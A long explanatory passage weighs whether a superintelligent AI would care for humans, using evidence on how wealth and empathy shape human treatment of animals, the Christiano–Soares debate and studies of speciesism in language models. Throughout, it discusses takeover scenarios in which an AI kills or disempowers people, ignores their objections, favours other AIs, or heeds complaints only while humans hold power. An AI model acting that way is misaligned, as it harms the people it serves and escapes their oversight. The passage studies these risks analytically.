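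*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critique published in July 2026, asks how this happened. If people moved away because there was no work, the preserves would decay, since buildings, footpaths and even wildlife populations need upkeep. If governments planned the preserves, somebody had to decide which neighbourhoods to keep and what to do about residents who refused to leave. Leaving the choice to the market would tend to protect the wealthiest places. AI might not solve the upkeep problem, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and unwritten.

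The critique also contrasts the 99% with the 18.43% of land that was protected when the critique was published. This comparison is a little unfair, because the scenario counts whole cities as preserves. One commenter points out that people use land mostly for farming, which could move indoors if energy and labour became cheap enough, and doubts that even an early superintelligence would need more than 1% of the Earth's surface. If the commenter is right, land would be less of an obstacle than the critique suggests, but the questions of who decides and what they are trying to preserve would remain.

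In the comments, the critic notes that the scenario never explains what the preserves are for, and that preserving land for tourism is very different from preserving it for its own sake. The reason would also matter if an AI preserved people. If it wanted something to look at, it might keep only a few picturesque towns.

In the scenario, though, people divide up the land themselves, four years before anyone builds a superintelligence, and robots then protect it for them. The preserves would last beyond 2040 only if the superintelligence had its own reasons to keep them or people could still hold it to the agreement.

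## Whether wealth has made people kinder to animals

People spend only about 0.2% of world product on conservation, but some writers expect a superintelligent AI to be more generous because it would be so much richer. They point out that people in rich countries have cleaned up their rivers, let forests grow back and outlawed some of the cruellest ways of keeping animals. The argument runs roughly like this:

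1. The richer an agent is, the smaller the share of its resources it must give up to treat weaker beings well.
2. Over the past two centuries people have grown much richer, and as they did so they began to treat animals better.
3. A superintelligent AI would be far richer than any human society.
4. So it would probably treat people well.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. *Will farm animals always suffer?* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that keeping hens out of cages adds one or two cents to the cost of an egg. An American who eats 280 eggs a year would pay at most $5.60 extra, which is about 0.01% of an income of $60,000 but nearly 0.3% of an income of $2,000. The second premise is a historical claim that researchers can test. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the AI cares about people at least a little.

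The economics writer Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, is hopeful for a different reason. He thinks rich agents may stop wanting more. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he argues that people in rich societies now spend more on services instead of buying ever more goods, so they burden nature less and less. An AI that could rewrite its own desires might go further and make itself content with very little. Smith suggests letting fairly smart AIs do this, so they become harmless stoners.

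An AI that wanted something would have a reason not to change that desire, though, because it would then stop pursuing what it had wanted. People have recently begun to alter their own appetites with drugs such as Ozempic, but the effect on animals is unclear. Users eat less, but Works in Progress reports evidence that they shift towards protein-rich food to keep their muscles, so meat and dairy may make up a larger share of their diet.

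### The Kuznets curve and how economists test it

In a Kuznets curve, a harm first rises and then falls as a society grows richer. The economist Simon Kuznets proposed the pattern in 1955 for income inequality, and others later applied it to pollution. London's air grew dirtier for generations as Britain industrialised, but by 2000 it was less than a tenth as dirty as in 1853.

Economists usually test for the pattern by fitting the equation H = a + bY + cY², where H is the harm and Y is income per person. If b is positive and c is negative, the harm rises and then falls as income grows, peaking at Y = −b/(2c). Unless a fair number of countries have reached that income, the downward half of the curve is guesswork. Countries differ in many ways besides income, so it helps to follow the same countries over time.

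*Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) did this for meat in 79 countries from 1991 to 2018. With income in thousands of dollars and meat in grams of protein per person per day, it found b = 0.725 and c = −0.008. An extra $1,000 of income therefore adds about 0.57 grams a day in a country with $10,000 per person, but less than 0.1 grams in one with $40,000. The peak, calculated from the unrounded figures, is at $42,923.

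So meat eating seems to follow a Kuznets curve, but the curve offers animals little relief. Only 5% to 10% of the observations came from incomes above the peak, and the predicted fall is small. At an income of $60,000 per person, people would eat about 2.5 grams less than the peak of roughly 25 grams, which would bring them back to what people eat at about $26,000.

### The return of forests and wolves

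Forests fit the curve better. France has about twice as much forest as in the mid-nineteenth century. Works in Progress reports that countries usually stop losing forest when average income reaches $5,000 to $15,000, and that the worldwide rate of loss peaked in 1980. Higher crop yields have halved the farmland needed per person since the middle of the last century, so farmers have abandoned their poorest fields and trees have grown there.

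Large predators have come back too. Italy had about 100 wolves in the 1970s, after a long effort to wipe them out. By 2022 at least 21,500 wolves lived in Europe, about 58% more than ten years earlier, according to the veterinary paper *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*. Europe also has about 9,000 Eurasian lynx and 20,500 brown bears.

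Part of this recovery did not require anyone to become kinder. *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland* attributes the wolf's return to people moving from the country to cities, changes in land use, and legal protection. Italians left their hill farms after the Second World War mainly to earn a better living. Wolves benefited, though that was not the aim, just as frogs are harmed when a farmer drains a marsh to grow crops. The legal protection was deliberate, and without it people would probably have kept killing the returning wolves.

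*Can only poorer European countries afford large carnivores?* (Kojola, Hallikainen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether predators in 24 European countries follow a Kuznets curve, which would make them scarcest at middle incomes. Wolves were instead scarcest in the richest countries, and income alone accounted for about 80% of the differences in wolf density. The study's simpler equation implies roughly eight times as many wolves per square kilometre in a country with $10,000 per person as in one with $40,000. The pattern was weaker for bears and absent for lynx.

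This result compares countries at one moment, around 2010, so it is weak evidence on whether growing richer helps or hurts wolves. Britain, for example, has no wolves because people killed them off centuries ago. Kojola and colleagues suspect that politics explains much of the pattern. In Scandinavia, Finland and Germany, unlike in Poland and the Baltic countries, the right to hunt deer and elk comes with owning land, so landowners have a reason to see wolves as rivals. Wolves have since spread further into rich countries, but these countries started with almost none and still have fewer than their poorer neighbours.

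### Laws and attitudes

According to Works in Progress, 70% to 90% of people in countries as different as Sudan and Singapore say that farm animals can suffer and that their welfare matters. But in European surveys, 72% of the richest fifth of people said they would pay more for products from better-treated animals, compared with 42% of the poorest fifth. Shoppers often don't buy what they tell pollsters they would, but some of this willingness has changed how hens are kept. About 45% of American laying hens, 62% of European ones and 82% of British ones now live outside cages.

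Studies of animal protection law have reached different conclusions about the effect of wealth. The Australian animal protection group Voiceless, which scores countries for cruelty, found that richer countries had laws that tolerated less of it. In *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, Holst and Martens compared 48 countries using the A-to-G grades that the campaign group World Animal Protection had given their policies. Countries with stronger democracies and more animal protection groups tended to have stricter policies, but income had no significant effect.

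These results are compatible, because Voiceless looked at wealth alone while Holst and Martens allowed for the other factors. Rich countries may have more animal protection groups partly because their citizens can afford to support them. If so, Holst and Martens attributed some of the effect of wealth to the groups. Their results still suggest that money does little for animals unless people organise to use it for them.

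Attitudes to predators follow wealth even less closely. Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 10,807 people in 23 EU countries for *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth and hunting*. In every country, more people supported the return of wolves, bears and lynx than opposed it, but support was strongest in southern and eastern Europe. People were most accepting of hunting these animals in Scandinavia, which is richer, and in the Baltic countries.

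Most respondents outside Portugal said they would not contact a politician to support predators, which leaves the decisions to people with stronger feelings or interests. In June 2025 the EU ended its strict protection of wolves, and Sweden has announced plans to halve its wolf population.

### More meat and smaller animals

Farm animals have fared much worse as people have grown richer. Works in Progress reports that chicken farming begins to industrialise when average income reaches about $1,000, and that almost all pigs live in warehouses in countries where it exceeds $30,000. In Ezhou, China, two 26-storey buildings together produce more than a million pigs a year. Factory farming made meat cheap. In 1946 an American factory worker worked more than half an hour to buy a pound of chicken, and now it takes four minutes.

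Even where people eat less meat, more animals may be killed to feed them. Germans ate a fifth less meat in 2022 than in 1980, but the number of animals killed to feed the average German doubled, from about ten a year to about twenty. In 1980 these included six chickens, one and a half pigs and a third of a cow. By 2022 they included about 14 chickens, six farmed fish, not quite one pig and a sixth of a cow. Measured by weight, German meat consumption looks like a Kuznets curve just past its peak, but the number of animals killed is still rising.

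The economist Joshua Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, asked whether harm to animals rises and then falls as income grows. He looked at farming, laboratories, pets and the fur trade, and found that some measures had peaked while others showed no sign of it. The evidence of a peak was strongest for pets, though it came only from the United States. He did not find a similar improvement for farm animals. A later test in Finland found that the number of farm animals slaughtered each year did not peak between 1975 and 2008, although income per person roughly doubled.

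Animal experiments show a similar split between species. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality*, a summary of a 2013 study by Michael Morris, reports that experiments on rodents increased in high-income European countries, while the increase in experiments on cats and dogs seemed to be levelling off in the richest. Morris found that rich countries with more equal incomes ate less meat and had stricter animal laws, but he could not tell whether equality caused this or whether fairer societies also tend to be kinder to animals. The link between equality and stricter laws did not appear across American states.

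### Wild species and imported harm

Most tests on wild species have also failed to support the Kuznets curve. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* (Otero, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) found two multi-country comparisons that partly supported it, both for threatened birds and mammals. Several other studies, covering a range of land and water life, found no such curve or the reverse. In the United States, bird diversity first fell as the economy grew, then improved, then fell again. *Economic Inequality Predicts Biodiversity Loss* also found no Kuznets curve for threatened species in 45 countries. The strongest pattern there was that more unequal countries were losing more species.

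A country can also improve its own environmental record by importing goods. Otero and colleagues report that some rich countries used less raw material at home between 1990 and 2008 while their economies grew, but only because they imported goods that took a lot of material to make. Once researchers count those imports, the countries' use of materials rises with income. This weakens Smith's claim that rich societies burden nature less and less.

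People in rich countries can destroy habitat abroad by buying coffee, beef and timber. Nguyen Tien Hoang and Keiichiro Kanemoto estimated in 2021 that consumption in the G7 countries, a group of large rich democracies, caused the loss of about four trees per person per year, many of them in the tropics. Several of the countries they studied were gaining forest at home.

Otero and colleagues oppose economic growth as a policy goal, so they have a reason to look for failures of the curve. But they also report that carbon dioxide emissions in the United States and the EU fell between 2006 and 2016 while their economies grew, even when measured by what people there consumed. Harm can fall as a country grows richer, but this usually requires a substitute, such as natural gas for coal, and wild species have no substitute for land.

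### South Korea since 1961

South Korea has gone through these changes within one lifetime. Its income per person has risen roughly thirtyfold since 1961, when the average South Korean ate about four kilograms of meat a year. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* reports that this had increased by 1,935% by 2021, which brings it to about 80 kilograms. The population has also doubled, so the country eats about forty times as much meat as it did in 1961.

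People gained a great deal from this. South Korean men are about 15 centimetres taller on average than in 1961, partly because of better diets. But the suffering behind each kilogram of meat would have had to fall by about 95% for the average person's meat to cause no more suffering than it did in 1961. Instead, farms became more crowded, and most laying hens still live in cages. Meat eating may yet fall, because South Korea has only recently reached the income at which the 79-country curve peaks. Works in Progress lists South Korea in one place as a country where meat eating has levelled off and in another as one where it is still rising.

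Over the same period, South Koreans have become much kinder to some animals. In January 2024, after pet dogs had become common, parliament voted to ban breeding and slaughtering dogs for meat from February 2027. The government has replanted hillsides that people had stripped for firewood, and since 2004 conservationists have released Asiatic black bears in the southern mountains. The forests recovered partly because families switched to coal for heating and partly because the country imports about four-fifths of its grain, much of it for animal feed.

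About half a million dogs lived on South Korean meat farms when the country passed its dog meat ban, while it slaughters around a billion chickens a year. Wealth made it easy to compensate a few thousand dog farmers for closing, but it also made chicken an everyday food.

### Price, concern and power

Wealth could make people kinder to animals by making kindness more affordable, and the data support this well. Willingness to pay for better treatment rises with income, and according to Works in Progress, no poor country is known to have begun reducing the total suffering of its farm animals. New Zealand, with an average income of $45,000, probably has, and Germany and Sweden may have. But Japan and the United States are also rich and have done less, so wealth alone is not enough. It also matters whether a cheap alternative exists. Cage-free barns spread because they cost little, while the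 only lab-grown chicken in supermarkets costs more than $20 a pound and is 97% plants.

Wealth also increases people's power to do harm, and the evidence for this is at least as strong, since richer people eat more animals and use more land abroad. The first premise of the optimistic argument leaves this out. As people grow richer, treating one chicken well takes a smaller share of their income, but they also eat more chickens.

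The evidence that wealth makes people care more is much weaker. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in economic security give more weight to goals beyond their own survival, which could include the welfare of animals. In most of the countries that Chapron and colleagues surveyed, younger people supported the return of predators more than older people did, but in Greece and Sweden older people supported it more. People in poor countries, however, are about as likely as those in rich ones to say that farm animals matter. Harm has fallen most clearly for pets and, in some studies, for threatened birds and mammals, and people were already fond of many of these animals. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, when it was poorer than most countries are now.

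Wealth has therefore made people kinder to dogs but not to chickens. An AI that already cared about people, even slightly, could protect them more easily as it grew richer, but an indifferent AI would only gain more power to take what people need.

Farms may be a poor guide to what an AI would do, because chickens suffer there so that people can eat them, and an AI would probably want nothing like that from humans. The return of Europe's forests and wolves is not much more encouraging. They came back largely because people needed less land, and an AI with growing plans might need more.

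## Human empathy for animals and whether an artificial mind would share it

Whether a rich AI would protect people depends on whether it cares about them. Most people care about at least some animals, and psychologists and biologists have proposed several explanations. Each leads to a different guess about whether a superintelligent AI would feel anything similar for people.

### Where the concern comes from

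Babies have large eyes, round cheeks and big foreheads, and adults who see these features tend to want to look after them. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that puppies and other young animals set off the same response because they share these features. Other species also misdirect parental care. Birds and mammals occasionally adopt the young of another species, and cuckoos depend on other birds to raise their chicks. If this response is the main source of human concern for animals, an AI has no obvious equivalent, because it never had to raise helpless young.

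People may also understand others by using their own minds as a model. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares suggests that the brain uses much of the same machinery to represent other people as to represent itself, so imagining someone else's pain is a little painful. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from itself, and could then predict exactly how much something would hurt a person without being troubled by it. Soares argues that a detail of how a mind works can decide whether it learns to care, though he doesn't claim that AIs will definitely lack empathy.

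Concern for others also benefits the people who feel it, because those who reliably help their friends attract allies. Natural selection may have favoured sincere concern because others could detect fakes. Animals can't return favours or damage anyone's reputation, so on this account concern for them is a side effect, or a way of showing other people that one is kind. Soares argues that an AI could earn trust without adopting anyone else's wishes as its own, for example through a long record of honesty or a mind that its partners could inspect.

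Finally, people can be persuaded to care about animals. Darwin thought that sympathy for animals was one of the last moral qualities humans acquired, and that it spread through instruction and example. A superintelligence could follow any argument a philosopher can make, but understanding an argument for kindness does not by itself make an agent want to be kind. Reasoning also does not always favour animals. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when told to think emotionally than when told to deliberate. They think deliberation leads people to rank humans above animals, but to treat dogs, pigs, chimpanzees and elephants as roughly equal to one another.

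### Empathy and evolutionary distance

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, measured how far these feelings extend, using photographs of 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. They used only adults, because young mammals attract extra empathy, and left out domestic species, which people have bred partly to suit their own tastes.

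Each participant saw 22 pairs of photographs. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save from death. Of 3,509 participants, the researchers kept 2,347 European adults who had given complete and consistent answers. A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it.

Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell steadily the longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours. The decline stopped at about 611 million years, around the boundary between jawed vertebrates and the more distantly related lampreys and invertebrates. Beyond that, people seemed to feel about equally little empathy for all species. The scores for saving a life followed a similar but shallower curve. People were much less willing to save a tick than to save its relatives, and more willing to save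 an oak than other plants.

Miralles and colleagues think evolutionary distance matters because it roughly tracks visible resemblance, such as having a face and a front and back end. This fits the idea that people use their own minds as a model for others. But choosing between two pictures shows which species people prefer, not how much they care about either, and all the participants were European. These preferences can also change. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, notes that people often feel more compassion after learning how intelligent octopuses are or how some fish care for their young.

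An AI would have no ancestor in common with people. If its concern for people depended on resemblance, how much it cared would depend on which resemblances counted. A language model, an AI trained to predict text, writes much like a person but has no face, body or childhood, so humans might seem to it either very similar or very different.

### Favouring one's own species

People also favour humans simply for being human, so resemblance is not the whole explanation. Philosophers call this speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. *The moral standing of animals* (2019) found that people differ widely in how speciesist they are, that the trait is stable, and that it tends to go along with other forms of prejudice.

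Defenders of putting humans first often say that humans matter more because they can reason and plan. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this explains why people favor humans. It asked 250 Americans who should get medicine when a human with severe mental impairments and a chimpanzee had the same deadly disease and there was enough for only one. The chimpanzee had equal or greater mental abilities, and both could suffer equally. When their abilities were equal, more than three-quarters of participants chose the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 66% still chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee.

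In another experiment, the researchers described chimpanzees with human or superhuman abilities. In choices where the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53% favoured the human and 29% the chimpanzee. Intelligence therefore made some difference, but species mattered more. In later experiments, many participants said that every being, human or not, should put its own species first. By that principle, an AI would do nothing wrong by putting other AIs ahead of people.

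Children are less inclined than adults to put humans first. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study in which most children aged five to nine chose to save ten dogs over one person, while most adults chose the person even over a hundred dogs. In the newer study, 152 children and 155 adults in the United States and Spain heard a story about magic snow that had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer, then had to decide which of two sinking boats to rescue.

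Scores in the study ranged from −1 for choosing the person to 1 for choosing the monkey. When a clever person faced an equally clever monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and children −0.14, and the Spanish results were almost the same. When the monkey was cleverer than any person, children in both countries leaned towards the monkey, at 0.41 and 0.45, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person. Children's choices in such puzzles may not predict how they would act, but the results suggest that people learn much of their preference for humans as they grow up, so an AI could learn it too.

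### Meat and the minds of animals

Many people care about animals and also eat them. Psychologists call this the meat paradox, and one way people seem to resolve it is by thinking less of the animals' minds. Brock Bastian and colleagues reported this in a 2012 study of 66 Australian students. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 959 American meat eaters.

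Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. One animal's caption said that it would move to other paddocks and eat grass, and the other's said that it would go to slaughter. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far each animal had 15 mental capacities, such as fear, joy and planning. On average, they rated the animal bound for slaughter 4.66 and the other 4.81. The difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation, but with so many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

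In another part of the study, participants rated 32 species and were less willing to eat those they thought had more of a mind. But participants who credited animals in general with richer minds than other participants did were hardly less willing to eat them. Jacobs and colleagues did not test vegetarians, who should not show the same bias because they have no meat eating to justify.

An agent that felt nothing for animals would have no need to play down their minds, so meat eaters' tendency to do so is evidence that people care a little about animals. It is also evidence that a little care can give way when a being's suffering is useful. An AI that cared slightly about people but wanted something that harmed them could similarly come to underrate human minds, while an indifferent AI could judge them accurately and still do the harm.

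### Christiano's argument from human kindness

In 2023 Soares argued on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, that broad concern for other beings is part of humanity's particular inheritance and that AIs would not acquire it automatically. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, accepted the claim as stated in a comment, but objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

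Christiano was asking only about tiny amounts of what he called kindness, meaning the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought handing over control would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

He argued that humans clearly use more than a millionth of their resources this way. They kill cows when it helps them get something they want, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were about 90% confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth. Humans are the only powerful minds anyone has observed, so he thought it was bold to be that sure the next would be at least a million times less kind. He added that a mind with many jumbled desires has many chances to include a kind one, and that using so few resources would barely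 disadvantage an agent, so competition would do little to eliminate that desire.

A millionth of the world's annual economic output is about $106 million. The ASPCA, a single American charity that mostly helps dogs and cats, spends more than twice that each year. Conservation spending is about 2,000 times that millionth, though much of it serves human purposes or protects species without regard to what individual animals want. So humans probably do meet Christiano's figure, but the care is spread very unevenly, and most chickens get almost none.

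### The objections he answered

Nobody designed humans to be kind, but they turned out a little kind anyway. This counts against one reason Christiano considered for expecting no kindness at all from an AI, which is that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals they want.

Another objection to using human kindness as evidence about AI is that it commits the sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Humans may be mistaking their own quirk for a general feature of minds. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake with art, because people ask whether an AI would like art only because they like it themselves. But he argued that any species that built a powerful AI, whether or not the species was kind, would want to know whether the AI would spare it. Humans did not pick the question because they are kind, so their kindness is fair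 evidence about the answer.

Others say that human kindness is just misfiring parental instinct, or a by-product of fitting the plan for a brain into a small genome. Christiano replied that AI training has its own shortcuts and pressures that could produce kindness. Developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for pleasing people and seeming kind. He saw no reason why these pressures should fail when cruder ones worked on humans. People can also tell their own children from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them, so kindness can't simply be a failure to tell them apart.

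Humans are only one example, so their kindness cannot show that kindness is common among possible minds. Christiano still thought this one observable case was stronger evidence than the belief that kindness is rare, which he considered a guess. Yudkowsky had supported that guess with a list of about ten peculiarities that made humans kind, such as their need to trade favours, their use of empathy to predict one another and their religions. Christiano thought the list weakened Yudkowsky's case, because if many things can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have some of them.

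The chance that a new mind would be kind depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and the mind has an even, independent chance of having each one. If any one of them is enough, the chance of no kindness is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten are needed, the chance of any kindness is about one in a thousand. Christiano thought each cause adds a little by itself, while Soares thinks the details must fit together in a particular way. A single example of a kind mind cannot show which of them is right.

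Christiano accepted one argument against his position. Natural selection shaped humans while they were not very intelligent and largely stopped before they could reason their way past their kind impulses, whereas developers can keep training an AI as it grows more intelligent. He agreed that if kindness were a significant handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it.

### Soares's reply

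Soares agreed that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on people's wishes in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would find the right way. An AI might grant wishes without safeguards, and only the most careful people would survive what they asked for. He also asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's wishes would let the baby grow up.

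Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but would rather spend the money helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expected humans who met a young alien civilisation to teach it their own values instead of giving it what it asked for. So even people's kindness comes mixed with a desire to change those they help. In his view, an AI would prefer to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something it liked better than granting humans' wishes.

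Christiano replied that most people would not help in this way, and would try something else if creatures hated the help on offer. He imagined members of a weaker species, able to speak clearly, discussing whether humans were about to murder them. He thought it would be strange for one of them to insist that humans would be kind in a way as bad as murder. Respecting others usually includes leaving them free to run their own lives, and an AI could avoid killing people without a complete theory of what they really want.

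Soares answered that the danger was subtler. Because people's wishes are not very consistent, an AI could grant them one at a time, with people approving each step, and lead people to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers great power before they have the wisdom to use it. Still, the discussion led him to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them, and he put its probability at one in a thousand or more.

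Christiano seems right that most people who want to help will stop when the other side clearly objects, but governments sometimes haven't stopped. From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools meant to replace their languages and cultures with its own. Many officials thought they were helping, and parents who objected had little power to stop them. Kindness that ignores objections is therefore common enough in humans to worry about in an AI, though the Canadian government also wanted Indigenous land.

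People would get much more from a trillionth of an AI's resources if the AI were patient. *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* estimates that leaving Earth to humans would take roughly a trillionth of an AI's resources, within a few factors of ten, if the AI values the far future as much as the present. An AI that eventually controlled 100 billion stars like the sun could give people a trillionth of their light, which is about 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. But a trillionth of the sunlight reaching Earth today is only about 170 kilowatts, enough for about 70 people at the current average rate of energy use. People would first have to survive the early years, when Earth would make up most of the AI's resources.

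### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They deny that an AI which behaves well 95% of the time must be 95% good and will therefore give people a fair share of the future. They imagine an AI with every human value except a taste for novelty. Such an AI might make everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, but they use the example to argue that giving an AI most human values is different from giving it all of them at a low priority.

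Yudkowsky and Soares list ways things could still go badly if an AI wanted free people to get what they want, as one desire among billions. It might satisfy people's spite and vengeance along with their love, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human brains into a computer and leave them alone, and the first copy to master the system could rule it until the stars died. The AI's other desires could also lead it to edit people, as humans might edit parasites.

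They think these outcomes are also unlikely, because they mostly expect that AIs won't pick up such a desire, and that it wouldn't survive once an AI began changing itself. They allow that developers might one day build an AI that does what people mean without having to list every human value, but they think today's methods are nowhere near that.

The list makes a good case that "caring a little" can mean many things, but it does not show how likely the good versions are. In several of the bad outcomes, an AI sees people object and carries on anyway. Whether it would do so depends on whether its concern for people included concern for their objections, which Christiano thinks is a common part of caring. Training that rewards AIs for responding to complaints gives some reason to agree with him, though an AI might respond only while people still had power over it.

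### What language models have learned about animals

How people have treated animals may also influence how AIs behave, because AIs learn from human writing, which contains cruelty, affection, recipes and arguments for animal rights. *Speciesism in everyday language* measured how people rank animals in their writing, using models that place words close together when people use them in similar contexts. Words for concern were closer to words for pets than to words for farm animals. They were even farther from words for wild animals, perhaps because farmers often write about caring for their animals.

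In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested chatbots with about 1,000 questions and with measures that psychologists use on people. The models usually recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They often justified harming farm animals and refused to justify harming other animals. Their stated attitudes were slightly less speciesist than people's, but when they had to choose, they saved one human over several animals more often than people did.

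In that study, the models seemed to favor one species over another mainly because of mental ability. When a human and an animal had equal abilities, the models showed no preference, and they tended to save a more capable animal over a less capable human. This is almost the opposite of what Caviola found in people. A superintelligence that valued minds this way could be dangerous, because it would be far more capable than any human and so would have a reason to put itself first.

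Another 2025 study, *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues, used 4,350 questions, many taken from the discussion site Reddit. Other language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The scores differed considerably between models and between kinds of animal. So the attitudes depend partly on developers' choices, not only on the human writing that all the models share. These tests measure what models write when asked, which may differ from what they would do with real power.

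### Would treating animals better make AI kinder?

Rise for Animals fears that AIs will learn from people to use the weak, which would be a reason to treat animals better. One objection is that developers who could teach an AI to care about the weak could instead teach it to care about humans, and people would not need to change how they treat animals. If developers could not control what an AI cared about, they could hardly count on it to draw the intended lesson from the treatment of animals. It might learn to respect beings that feel pain or beings that can do mathematics, or it might learn nothing at all. It would also have no particular reason to group people with other animals.

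This objection works best if developers have either complete control or none, but they have partial control and cannot fully predict how training on one subject will affect behaviour on another. A broad habit of concern might also hold up better than a rule about humans, for instance if the AI came to define "human" in some strange way. Some evidence supports this. In *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals*, Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 artificial documents designed to encourage compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of that compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained the more usual way, on examples of good answers. It also became more compassionate towards people.

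But that result suggests that writing documents is a better way to influence AI than reforming farms. A few thousand documents cost almost nothing, while changing how people raise more than 70 billion chickens a year would take decades, which may be too slow to affect the first superintelligence. Models also learn mainly from what people write, and very little of that mentions the billions of chickens in barns. The chickens' own welfare is a much stronger reason to reform farms than the effect on AI.

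The effect of the documents did not last, either. The model trained on them lost its advantage after further training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. This happened even though the examples did not penalise compassion, the condition under which Christiano expected training to remove kindness. AI companies put models through far more training than that before release, so any kindness that models absorb from human writing would need deliberate reinforcement to last.

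## Competition for land and dependence on living nature

How people treat animals depends on what people need as well as how much they care. Humans have to eat, so they compete with other animals for land, water and food. They rely on living nature to grow that food, which gives them a selfish reason not to destroy all of it. An AI would not need food or living nature, so it might harm people less than people have harmed animals, or more.

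### The land people farm

A thousand years ago people farmed less than 4% of the world's habitable land, which excludes ice and desert. They now farm 44% of it, about 48 million square kilometres, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). Livestock and their feed crops take up four-fifths of that farmland, but meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17% of the world's calories. FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* puts farmland's share lower, at about 37%, because it includes glaciers and deserts in the total. Farming also takes 72% of the fresh water that people withdraw, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*.

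FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports that total farmland shrank by 2% over those years, because pasture lost 150 million hectares while cropland gained about 80 million. This helps wild animals less than it seems to. Cropland shrank mainly in North America and Europe but grew by 75 million hectares in Africa and 25 million in South America, and a ploughed field supports far fewer wild species than grazed savanna does.

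### When competitors can share a habitat

A species' niche is its position in an ecosystem, including both the conditions it needs to survive and its role among other species (Polechova and Storch 2008, *Ecological Niche*). According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species with the same niche cannot live together indefinitely, because even a slight advantage lets one of them take over. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized this as "complete competitors cannot coexist."

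The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested the idea in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. He gave them fresh water every day and a steady supply of food. One species took an early lead, but the other recovered and eliminated it. When Gause changed the food and water, the species that had lost survived.

Ecologists usually describe such contests with an equation that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s:

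dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, and r₁ is how fast species 1 grows when it is rare. K₁ is the number of species 1 the habitat could support without species 2. The overlap, α, measures how much one member of species 2 takes from species 1, compared with what another member of species 1 would take. A matching equation describes species 2, and for simplicity α can be the same in both.

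Suppose species 2 has filled the habitat, so that N₂ = K₂. A few members of species 1 can then increase only if K₁ is greater than αK₂. Species 2 can recover from near extinction only if K₂ is greater than αK₁. If the two need exactly the same things, α is 1, the conditions cannot both hold, and the species with the larger K displaces the other. If α is 0.5, they can coexist as long as each K is less than twice the other. If one K is a hundred times the other, the weaker species survives only if α is below 0.01. *Species coexistence in a changing world* states the general rule that species coexist when the differences between their niches outweigh the differences in their competitive ability.

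The competitive exclusion principle often fails outside the laboratory. Dozens of species of plankton live in the same water on the same few nutrients, perhaps because conditions change before any one species can displace the others. Savile (1960) pointed out in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that Arctic plants with almost identical needs often grow side by side because the harsh climate matters more than competition. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* examined which fish live together on reefs and found no strong signs of exclusion.

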